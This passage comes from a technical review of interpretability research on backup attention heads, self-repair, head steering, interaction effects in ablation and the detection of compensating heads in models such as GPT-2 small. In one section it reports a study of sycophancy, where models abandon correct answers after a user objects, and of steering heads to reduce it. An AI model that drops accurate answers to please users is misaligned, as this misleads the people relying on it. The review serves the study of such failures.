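The explanations predict different timing during training. If a backup head is just a later head that can do the same job, it should learn to copy names at about the same time as the name movers. If natural dropout is responsible, backups should grow stronger after periods when the name movers weaken. If the suppressing heads correct overconfidence, they should appear once the model has become overconfident.

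No published study appears to have followed backup heads through training to test this. McDougall and colleagues proposed examining saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see why suppressing heads form, but left that for later work.

The evidence is better for the last stage of training, instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues compared their four instruction-tuned models with the versions that had only learned to predict text, and the main counterweights responded in both. In the earlier versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral, these units restored about a quarter of the lost preference for the right answer, compared with about a tenth after instruction tuning. The compensation in these models must therefore have developed while they were learning to predict text.

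## What happens when a head is steered instead of removed?

Steering a head leaves it running but changes its output or its attention pattern. Later parts of the model may still compensate. Ahmad and colleagues found that many of these parts respond roughly in proportion to an earlier signal, so a partial change should produce a partial response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also reports compensation for heads that kept working with rounded weights. But when a researcher steers a head's attention, the head itself can offset part of the change, which is easy to mistake for compensation by a later head.

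### Three ways to steer a head

One method adds a vector v to the head's output z:

z → z + α · v

The vector v determines what the head writes more of, and α determines how much. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) used this method to make models answer in verse. Their v was the head's average output on prompts asking for verse minus its average on prompts asking for prose.

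Another method multiplies the output by a number:

z → m · z

Multiplying a head's output by m weakens the head when m is between 0 and 1 and strengthens it when m is above 1, while m = 0 is zero ablation. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) scales a head's output at every position in the text, which also changes any effect the head has on the answer through earlier positions.

The third method changes where the head looks. Before a head divides up its attention, it computes a score sⱼ for each token j. The researcher adds a bias bⱼ to the scores of chosen tokens:

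Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ + bⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + bₖ)

A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4, and a bias of −2 divides it by the same factor. The head then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Query steering is an indirect version of this. The researcher adds a vector r, multiplied by a strength λ, to the head's query. If kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the length of the key vector, the effect is the same as a bias of:

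bⱼ = λ (r · kⱼ) / √d

Here the researcher doesn't choose the tokens. Those whose keys point the same way as r gain attention relative to the others.

### Attention has to go somewhere

A head's attention shares add up to 1, so a token can lose attention only if other tokens gain it. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to token A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C. A bias of −2 on A changes the shares to about 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21. The head now copies about twice as much from B and C as before, although no other head has changed.

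If B also contains the answer, the model may still get it right, and a researcher who looked only at the final output might mistakenly conclude that a later head had compensated. If a later head were really compensating, it would attend more to A, or copy more from it, because the steered head no longer did.

One way to avoid the redistribution is to leave the attention alone and scale only what the head copies from chosen tokens. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do this, and point out that the contributions of all other tokens then stay the same. If mⱼ = exp(bⱼ) is the multiplier for token j, the two methods are closely related:

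output with biased attention = output with scaled copying / Σⱼ mⱼAⱼ

The A's are the original shares. The two outputs point in the same direction and differ only in size. In the example, the sum is 0.48, so biasing the attention gives an output about 2.1 times as large as scaling the copying does. Running both versions would therefore help separate the effects. If the model still gives the answer only when the researcher biases the attention, the head's own redistribution of attention is the more likely explanation.

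### Which tokens lose attention?

In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) measured this redistribution in audio language models. Each recording contained six people speaking in turn, and the model had to describe what one of them, the target speaker, talked about. Without steering, three models described the target speaker on 6% to 16% of trials, below the 17% expected from guessing. Das then chose 100 heads in each model, added B to their attention scores for the target speaker's part of the recording, and subtracted B for the other five speakers. With this change, the models described the target speaker on 91% to 99% of trials.

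One would expect the target to take attention from the other speakers. In Ultravox, the one model where Das checked, this was true only when the bias was weak:

| Strength of the bias (B) | Share of the gain taken from other speakers | Share taken from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 93% |

"Everything else" is the text of the prompt and the attention sink, an early token that heads attend to heavily without getting any information about the input. At a strength of 5, the prompt and the sink each supplied about 41% of the gain.

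Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. Suppose a head gives 0.02 of its attention to the target, 0.10 to the other speakers and 0.88 to everything else. With B = 2, the target's share rises to 0.14, and 71% of the gain comes from the other speakers. With B = 5, the target's share rises to 0.77, but 87% of the gain comes from everything else, because the other speakers started with only 0.10.

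Steering was already close to its maximum at B = 5, succeeding in 98.7% of trials. But it also reduced the heads' attention to tokens that normally receive most of it. For each head, Das found the smallest group of tokens that received 80% of its attention in the unedited model. At B = 5, this group lost at least a tenth of its attention in 76% of the combinations of head, recording and target speaker. This may be harmless if the lost attention was on the sink rather than on the question in the prompt. Das suggests biasing the sink alone to see how much of the steering effect remains, but has not run that experiment.

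The 80% measure comes from *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), a study of query steering. The paper calls the tokens in the group "focus tokens". In texts of about 250 tokens, a head typically had fewer than 30 focus tokens. Query steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest of the text, and stronger steering moved more.

This seems to be a large part of why query steering damages other abilities. When Luo and colleagues used it to change the attitudes that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expressed, the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. In one case, the steered model wrote that the price of a pizza was missing, although the problem stated it.

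Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention unchanged, so only differences between tokens matter. For a focus token a and another token b, steering changes the gap between their scores by:

change in gap = λ r · (kₐ − k_b) / √d

Luo and colleagues first tried removing the parts of r that changed any tokens' scores relative to each other. This protected the model's other abilities but also removed most of the steering effect. Query steering works only by shifting attention between tokens, so preventing all such shifts also prevents the steering.

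Their solution was to block only the movement between focus tokens and the rest. They collected the key differences kₐ − k_b from ordinary tasks, found the few directions that accounted for most of them, and subtracted the part of r that lay along those directions:

r_new = r − U Uᵀ r

The correction removes the directions given by the columns of U, but attention can still move from one focus token to another. It changed the steering vectors of only the 20% of heads most at risk. Accuracy on the maths problems recovered to 66.6%, and the steering kept over 95% of its strength. Large losses of attention to focus tokens became 3 to 10 times rarer.

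Luo and colleagues steered every head in every layer at once. Their measurements therefore don't show whether a later head's attention changed because they had steered that head or because earlier heads had changed its input.

### Steering what a head writes

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steered heads by adding vectors to their outputs. They studied models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the model is giving in. They then chose the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each head's output away from the direction its probe associated with giving in.

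Steering along the chosen direction reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma 3 (4 billion). Random vectors also reduced the share in Llama, to 42.7%, so about a third of the improvement there may have had little to do with the chosen direction. In Gemma, random vectors increased the share slightly.

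The effect was smaller on other sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, steering reduced Llama's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%, about the same as with an instruction to stay truthful (58.3%).

The chosen heads attended more than others to the user's objection and to the model's own apology. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing this attention. But adding a vector to a head's output can't change what that head attends to in the same step. It could change what later heads attend to, or what the same head attends to when the model writes its next token. The attention measurements don't show whether either change happened, because they compare heads that had accurate probes with heads that didn't, rather than the same heads with and without steering.

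### Do later heads look where the steered head no longer looks?

Steering can work even if no head changes which tokens it attends to. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze every attention pattern while adding a steering vector to the residual stream, and the steering effect fell by only 8.83% across three model families. The heads could still copy different information from the same tokens.

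The attention patterns matter much more in looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) reports the results of copying only the attention patterns from a steered run into an unsteered one. In a model called Ouro, this produced 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering. In a smaller model, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 61.6%. How much of a steering effect depends on changes in attention therefore varies with the model and the kind of steering.

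Neither experiment tests whether later heads take over. Timkey and Linzen (2026) came closer to testing this in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* They studied four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In "The flower by the bed is", these heads should attend from "is" to "flower". The researchers forced all four to attend only to "bed" and tested whether the model now preferred a continuation that suits a bed ("made") to one that suits a flower ("blooming").

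A preference score of 1 matches the model's behaviour on "The flower is", and a score of 0 matches its behaviour on "The bed is". The average score across the sentences fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject.

Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information may also exist elsewhere in the network. The four heads are in layers 2 to 6, so many later heads could have supplied it, but the researchers did not record those heads' attention. Another possible explanation is that, because "bed" comes after "flower", earlier heads had already copied information about the flower to "bed", where the redirected heads could still read it. The four heads may also matter less than we would expect from their attention. On this measure, their effect was not reliably larger than that of four random heads, but it was reliably larger on a second measure that covered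 the whole vocabulary.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers changed a neuron's activity at one token and measured how much selected heads attended to that token from the end of the text. Some heads responded to large changes in only one direction, and others responded to large changes in either direction. When McDougall and colleagues strengthened a name mover's signal, the heads that suppress names attended more to the correct name, so strengthening a head can also cause other heads to counteract it. Neither experiment tested whether suppressing one head's attention to a token makes another head attend to it more.

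No published study appears to have tested whether later heads compensate when a head is steered. Most evidence of compensation comes from ablation. For example, the contribution of backup head 10.6 tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. The graded responses that Ahmad and colleagues found make it reasonable to infer that later heads would also compensate for steering. This inference is weakest for the heads that matter most here, backup heads 10.1 and 10.6, which showed no reliable response in that study's main analysis.

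A direct test would bias one head's attention away from a token, at several strengths, and record how much every later head attends to that token. Other heads in the same layer would serve as a control, because they can't respond to the steered head. Freezing the later heads' attention would then show whether their response had been helping. The test could still miss a later head taking over, since that head might read the same information from a different token.

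### Choosing which heads to steer

If steering one head barely changes the model's answer, the head may still be important. Later heads may have compensated, other heads may have been doing the same job already, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction or strength. Steering several heads together is therefore worth trying before ruling any out.

Das found that steering worked much more often when it used more heads. In Ultravox, steering the top 25 heads succeeded on 28% of trials, the top 50 on 69%, and all 100 on 98%. A random two thirds of the 100 worked nearly as well as the full set, averaging 86% to 92% success in two models and 94% in the third.

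The effects of separate heads may just add up, so these results don't show that later heads were compensating when Das steered fewer heads. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a clearer example of heads sharing a task. When the researchers steered heads in a model's final layer one at a time, no single head recovered all of the gain that depended on that layer's attention. Later heads could not have caused this shortfall, because the final layer has none after it.

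Zeng and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which heads to steer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a system message, which should take priority, and a user message that contradicted it, for example by asking for lower case instead of upper case. They multiplied what the heads copied from the system's instruction by 3.5 and what they copied from the user's by 0.25.

Their own rule uses direct effects. It selects every head through which the user's instruction adds more to the logit of the model's first output token than the system's instruction does. The table shows how often the model followed the system message, averaged over four types of prompt, and how often its output broke down into repetition:

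| Heads steered | Followed the system message | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – |
| Chosen by direct effect | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Chosen by gradient | 82.4% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half of all heads | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those not chosen by direct effect | 9.8% | 0.38% |

The choice of heads matters, because steering all the heads that the rule rejected did almost nothing. But for this task, the simplest option, steering every head, worked slightly better than steering only the heads the rule selected. Steering every head also made repetitive output 14 times as common, which Zeng and colleagues stress, but the rate was still below 0.3%.

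The gradient rule estimates how a small change in each head would affect the output, including through any response from later layers. The direct-effect rule leaves out those responses. The two rules performed almost equally well, so the responses from later layers seem to have made little difference to which heads were worth steering here. Neither rule is designed to find backup heads.

In Llama 3.1, several heads also share the same copied information, so scaling it for one head scales it for the whole group. Zeng and colleagues steered a group if any head in it met their rule.

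Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the response. They patched one head at a time from a prompt asking for verse into a prompt asking for prose, and measured how much more likely the verse response became. Across three models and three tasks, this method worked better than choosing heads by probe accuracy when they steered only a few heads. The heads that Genadi and colleagues selected with probes may therefore not have been the best ones to steer.

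Attention is not a reliable guide to which heads to steer either. Das ranked heads by how much they attended to the speaker in question, and separately by how much of their attention to the recording shifted when the question changed. In Ultravox, the top 100 heads from each ranking had only four in common. Steering the first set succeeded on 1.7% of trials, compared with 99.0% for the second. The first set was also about 17 layers earlier on average, which may explain part of the difference.

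Comparing the chosen heads with a single random set can also mislead. Das drew five random sets of 29 heads from the same layers of Ultravox, and their success rates ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%.

All of these rules score heads individually. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead describes a search that adjusted a whole selection of 32 heads together to find ones that work well as a group. The chosen groups had larger effects than random groups of the same size from the same layers. Such a search could in principle find heads that matter only in combination, which individual scores tend to miss.

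Steering more heads can also cause more side effects. In the experiments by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, steering more heads or steering them more strongly helped up to a point, then performance levelled off and later fell. Changing only part of each head's output can limit the damage. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, removed a few directions associated with gender bias from the outputs of selected heads in four models. This reduced the measured bias in all four and harmed their general language ability less than setting the same heads to zero.

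## Why can testing heads one at a time name the wrong ones?

To find the heads behind a behaviour, researchers often ablate them one at a time and rank them by how much worse the answer gets. Gong and colleagues point out that compensation can distort this ranking in two ways. A primary head looks weak because later heads make up for its loss. A backup head looks irrelevant because it contributes little while the primary head is still working. A researcher who makes both mistakes could conclude that neither head matters, even if removing the two together would ruin the answer.

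### OR pairs and AND pairs

The problem also arises when two heads always do the same job and neither responds to the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a small imaginary circuit. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the right answer on their own. The output is 1 if the model gets the answer right and 0 if it doesn't.

In a healthy run, both heads work. If a researcher breaks A by replacing its output with its output on an altered prompt, B still supplies the answer. The output stays at 1, so A scores 0, and so does B when tested the same way. The researcher could instead start from a run on the altered prompt, where neither head works and the output is 0. Copying in A's output from the healthy run then raises the output to 1, so A scores 1, and B does too when tested this way.

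If the correct answer depends on both heads, the scores reverse. Breaking either head ruins the answer, but restoring one has no effect while the other is still broken.

| | Score from breaking one head | Score from restoring one head |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 |

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. In an OR pair, either head is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Most studies that rank heads do so by breaking them, which tests only for necessity, so they tend to miss OR pairs.

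### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, generalise this to any head in a transformer. Let Y(rest, head) be the model's output, where 1 stands for the normal prompt and 0 for the altered one. Y(1, 0), for example, is the output when the model runs on the normal prompt but the head's output comes from the altered one. Later layers are free to respond in every run. Then:

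breaking score = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

restoring score = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = breaking score − restoring score

The paper calls the restoring score the pure effect. The usual patching score, which comes from breaking a head, equals the pure effect plus an interaction. The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Subtracting the pure effect from the usual score gives an interaction of (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1 for the OR pair and (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = +1 for the AND pair.

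Suppose heads A and B are each represented by 0 or 1. The AND pair computes A × B, and the OR pair computes A + B − A × B. The interaction is the coefficient of A × B. If later layers only added up what they received, there would be no product, and the interaction would be zero. Real transformers multiply, divide and apply curved functions, so the interaction is usually not zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size depends on how much the change of prompt alters the head's output, how much it alters the information that goes around the head, and how strongly the later layers' functions curve.

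The choice of altered prompt therefore matters a great deal. The researchers ranked all the heads of a model by breaking score and by restoring score, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

| Task | Altered prompt | Model | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task | the two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
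| Name task | three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task | three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Later year | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

(In the "later year" task, the model has to complete a text like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year after 1732.)

The two scores can agree closely and still rank the heads wrongly. When the two names are swapped, the altered sentence still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same thing on both prompts, and neither score shows their contribution. The breaking score would then leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, but it ranks one of them second when the altered sentence uses three unrelated names instead.

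Some standard tests of circuit-finding methods also hide the problem. These tests use small transformers compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found practically no interaction in 99 of them, so a method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

### Scores in the name-copying circuit

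The two scores give very different pictures of the heads that complete "John gave a drink to". This table shows some of them, using altered prompts with three unrelated names. The ranks, in brackets, are out of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small:

| Head | Role | Restoring score | Breaking score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 (2nd) | −0.47 (142nd) | −1.56 |
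| 10.0 | name mover | 0.82 (3rd) | 0.38 (10th) | −0.44 |
| 8.6 | turns attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133rd) | 1.21 (1st) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | induction head | 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 (2nd) | +1.06 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token head | 0.00 (63rd) | 0.54 (5th) | +0.54 |

Head 9.9 has by far the largest restoring score, but breaking it lowers performance by only 0.29. Head 9.6 looks even less useful, because the model does better on average without it. But when Wang and colleagues froze the other heads so that none could compensate, head 9.6 clearly helped.

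Part of the gap probably comes from copy suppression by head 10.7. The altered run's prompt has other names, so 10.7 has no "Mary" to attend to and suppress. A name mover's output patched in from the healthy run therefore has its full effect.

For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the restoring score also varied from prompt to prompt by more than the size of its average.

Because groups of heads interact, ablating every head can do less harm than ablating only the circuit. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 circuit heads together, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing all the heads did less harm than replacing only the circuit heads on 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts.

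The other 118 heads explain the difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they were helping, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so in that case they were pushing towards the wrong name. If the intact logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating all the heads leaves the two names roughly level, and ablating only the circuit leaves the wrong name ahead by more than 1. A single score for each head can't capture this, because whether these 118 heads help or harm the answer depends on which other heads are active.

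The same problem occurs with MLP layers. In the "later year" task, ablating one early MLP layer alone lowered GPT-2 small's score by 0.374, and ablating the next layer alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### Why restoring heads doesn't solve the problem

Breaking heads hides OR pairs. Ranking heads by the restoring score instead brings the name movers back to the top, but it loses heads that supply them with information. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or help others detect it. The breaking score puts all nine in the top 26, while the restoring score puts only one of them there, head 5.5.

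These heads work in a chain, which behaves like the AND pair but with more than two members. A head that detects the second "John" is useful only if later heads pass the information on and the name movers act on it. In the altered run, no name is repeated and the other heads are processing different names, so restoring one head has almost no effect.

The interaction itself might seem a better guide, since it is negative for an OR pair and backups resemble one half of such a pair. It is indeed negative for five of the eight listed backups. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the three name movers and broke each backup again, the heads with the most negative interactions were mostly not the ones that had become more important:

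| Backup head | Interaction | Breaking score, name movers present | Breaking score, name movers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.6 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 9.0 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.2 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 11.9 | +0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | +0.18 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The two heads that gained most, 10.2 and 11.2, have interactions close to zero. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 have clearly negative interactions and gained almost nothing. Copy suppression may again be the reason. Any head that writes the right name triggers suppression in a healthy run, whether or not it is a backup, and this alone would make its interaction negative. It is also possible that 10.10 does more work once the name movers are gone, but that the breaking score misses this because other backups make up for 10.10 when the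 researcher breaks it as well.

### A backup that no single-head score can detect

A real backup can have no interaction. For example, a primary head P might write 1 on the normal prompt, while a backup B writes 1 only if P has written nothing. In a healthy run, P writes 1, B writes 0, and the answer is right. Breaking B changes nothing because B wasn't contributing. Restoring B in a broken run also changes nothing, because it only copies in the 0 that B wrote in the healthy run. Both scores are 0, and so is the interaction.

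A head N that never does anything would get the same scores as B. The two differ only when P is removed, because B then supplies the answer and N still does nothing.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can be identical in three respects in the intact model: their output, how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in that output, and the effect of ablating the head alone. Any score calculated only from these three facts must therefore give both heads the same value.

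In the example, we can write the backup's output as B = max(0, 1 − 2P) and the model's answer as P + B + N. When P is 1, B is 0 and stays at 0 unless P falls below 0.5, so weakening P slightly doesn't change B. The answer is equally sensitive to B and to N.

The proof shows only that such a case can exist, and it doesn't cover methods that look at a model's weights or ablate several heads at once. Real backups usually contribute a little in the intact model, which single ablation can weakly detect. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by single ablation, a listed backup ranked above an unlisted head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

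### Failures that need many heads

A much larger search also found failures that no single head produced. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to make 11 models talk like people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. They zeroed the outputs of chosen heads until a classifier trained on transcripts of real patients labeled the answer as the target type of aphasia.

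Of the 54 sets of heads found to cause the failure when removed, 50 contained two or more heads. No head in those 50 sets caused the failure alone, so testing heads one at a time would have missed them. In Llama-2-13B-chat, removing 101 heads turned a fluent story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

The researchers say this result follows mostly from how they built the sets, so it is weaker evidence of hidden interactions between heads than it seems. They tested the heads one at a time, then removed them together in order of their scores until the classifier's probability passed 0.5. A set could grow beyond one head only if no single head had passed that mark. They then put back every head they didn't need to remove, which explains why nearly all the remaining heads were necessary.

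In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads, more than 80%, could be removed one at a time without changing a word of the Cinderella story. This doesn't show that those heads are irrelevant, because the model always wrote its highest-scoring token, so removing a head could change the scores without changing the text. In Qwen3.5-2B, by contrast, only one of the 336 heads could be removed without changing the story.

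Many small losses could have added up until the story broke down, so the study doesn't show that later heads compensated for missing ones. Accumulated losses like these would also make single ablations misleading, even without backups or OR pairs.

### If either head would do, which one is responsible?

Ablating one head and checking the answer tests whether the answer would have been different without that head. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this test to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. In an OR pair, where either head alone is enough to produce the answer, neither head counts as a cause by this test, even though the pair produced the answer.

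Lewis later accepted that something can be a cause even if the effect doesn't depend on it, as long as a chain of dependences links the two. But such a chain doesn't always seem to be enough. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, yet it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Similarly, in self-repair, removing a name mover makes a backup act, and the backup keeps the answer right, but the removal does not cause the right answer.

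Mueller concludes that a test that measures only the model's final output will miss heads that matter by influencing other heads. But including all such influences can make the resulting circuit too large to understand.

Philosophers distinguish two situations in which either of two causes would have been enough to produce the effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls them overdetermination, where both causes operate, and preemption, where one operates and prevents the other from doing so. The OR pair is a case of overdetermination, and a primary head with a dormant backup is a case of preemption.

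In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern defines actual causes in a way that treats the two differently. Roughly, A is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome depends on A when we hold some other things at their actual values. A cause must also have no unnecessary parts.

Under Halpern's definition, a primary head is a cause of the model's answer, but its dormant backup is not. The backup writes nothing in the intact model, and if we freeze it at that output and remove the primary head, the answer disappears. Because this test freezes the backup, the definition supports judging a head by its direct effect.

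In the OR pair, removing A while holding B at its actual output changes nothing, so A alone is not a cause. Only A and B together are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern accepts this and notes that what we ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under the definition. Under the two earlier versions, A is a cause by itself.

Real heads fall between the two cases. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the listed backups already contributed to the right answer in the intact model and contributed about three times as much after the name movers were removed, so they acted partly as regular contributors and partly as backups. The name movers' direct effects supplied almost the whole logit difference, so removing them with every other component frozen would have left the two names with almost equal logits. By Halpern's definition, the name movers as a group were probably a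 cause of the right answer on many sentences but not all.

Critics object to how Halpern's definition handles some cases. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an example from Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang kills someone on its leader's orders, and any one member's action would have been enough. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader is a cause of the death. Similarly, if one head wrote the answer and also prompted a later head to write it, only the earlier head would count as a cause. Some later definitions instead count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough for the outcome. Under these definitions, each head in an OR pair is a cause.

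Halpern doubts that anyone can prove one definition of causation right, and thinks one can at best show that a definition is useful. Which definition is useful for attention heads depends on the researcher's purpose. It makes sense to name only the primary head when explaining an answer the model gave, since the backup did nothing, but a researcher who wants to stop the model from giving that answer has to suppress both heads.

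### When is single ablation good enough?

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair interferes with the search for circuits less than it might seem to. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide which heads belong in it, not measure each head's exact effect. Self-repair is usually incomplete, so removing an important head still has some effect. A few heads also matter far more than the rest. If one head is worth 2.0 logits and most others less than 0.1, the large head still shows an effect of 0.6 logits after the model makes up for 70% of its loss, which is well above most of the others.

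The name task partly supports this. Head 9.9's breaking score is only about a ninth of its restoring score, but it still ranks 12th of 144. Of the 26 heads with the highest breaking scores, 19 belong to the published circuit, compared with 14 of the top 26 by restoring score. Four of the seven circuit heads missing from the breaking-score top 26, including name mover 9.6, have large negative breaking scores, so ranking by absolute value would include them.

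Rushing and Nanda also say their defence can fail on some narrow sets of prompts, where the model may compensate completely or even do better without the head. Their evidence that repair is incomplete comes from ordinary text, but researchers usually look for circuits on narrow tasks. On the name task, the three smallest Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* made up for the whole loss. The amount of repair also varies between heads, so a head near the cutoff can fall on the wrong side of it.

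The defence doesn't extend to backup heads, because it relies on a head having a large effect that survives in reduced form, and a backup has little effect to begin with. In the name task, ranking heads by the size of their effects would still leave three circuit heads (9.0, 10.2 and 11.9) out of the top 26, and all three are listed as backups.

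## How can the backup heads be found?

Finding backup heads by testing every combination takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and a researcher would have to test each set on many prompts. Any practical method has to narrow the search, most directly by starting from primary heads the researcher already knows.

### Testing each head twice

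Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation. The researcher ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads already removed. A backup should matter little the first time and much more the second time, so the method ranks heads by how much their effect grows:

score of head u = E(effect of u, primary heads removed) − E(effect of u, primary heads present)

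The effect of ablating u is the resulting change in the logits of all tokens, and E measures its size. E is the variance of these changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. An equal change to every logit has no variance, so it doesn't contribute to E. The researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer to compute E.

As an example, take two primary heads, P1 and P2, and a possible backup B, and replace the full set of logits with a single logit difference:

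| Primary heads removed | With B | Without B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| P1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| P2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Both | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

B's effect grows by 0.7. Removing P1 alone accounts for 0.2 of this and removing P2 alone for 0.1. The other 0.4 appears only when both are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that the growth always equals the sum of all such interactions between the candidate and the removed heads:

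growth in the effect of u = Σ I(R and u), over every non-empty subset R of the primary heads

Here I(R and u) is the part of the joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. A researcher who tested B only in pairs would find 0.3 of the 0.7. Conditional co-ablation gets the whole sum from just the first and last rows of the table. It then subtracts the squared sizes, so B's score is 0.8² − 0.1² = 0.63.

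In GPT-2 small, this takes 283 forward passes over the prompts, in addition to the ordinary run, to cover the 141 heads other than the three name movers. With 48 prompts on one GPU, it took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B.

### How well it recovers the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen listed backup ranks above a randomly chosen unlisted head. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

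| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation, name movers present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate, name movers present | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation, name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Change in direct effect on the logit difference | 0.971 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Taking the same before-and-after difference of the best gradient estimate raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938.

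The ranking is less useful in practice than an AUC of 0.941 suggests, because so few of the heads are backups. Only four of the top eight heads were on the list, and about six of the top 20. The list is also imperfect, since heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't respond to the loss of the name movers, and some unlisted heads near the top may be real backups.

The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the answer and overall change to the output. When they removed the 16 best-matching sets, one at a time, instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to 0.40 on average. The method is less sensitive to missing heads than to wrong additions. Removing just one name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered it to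 0.74.

Freezing the normalisation raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. The listed backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads became negative. Rescaling therefore didn't create the signal, and removing it made the backups easier to distinguish from the other heads.

### Do the selected heads carry the compensation?

To test whether their top-ranked heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight listed backups instead.

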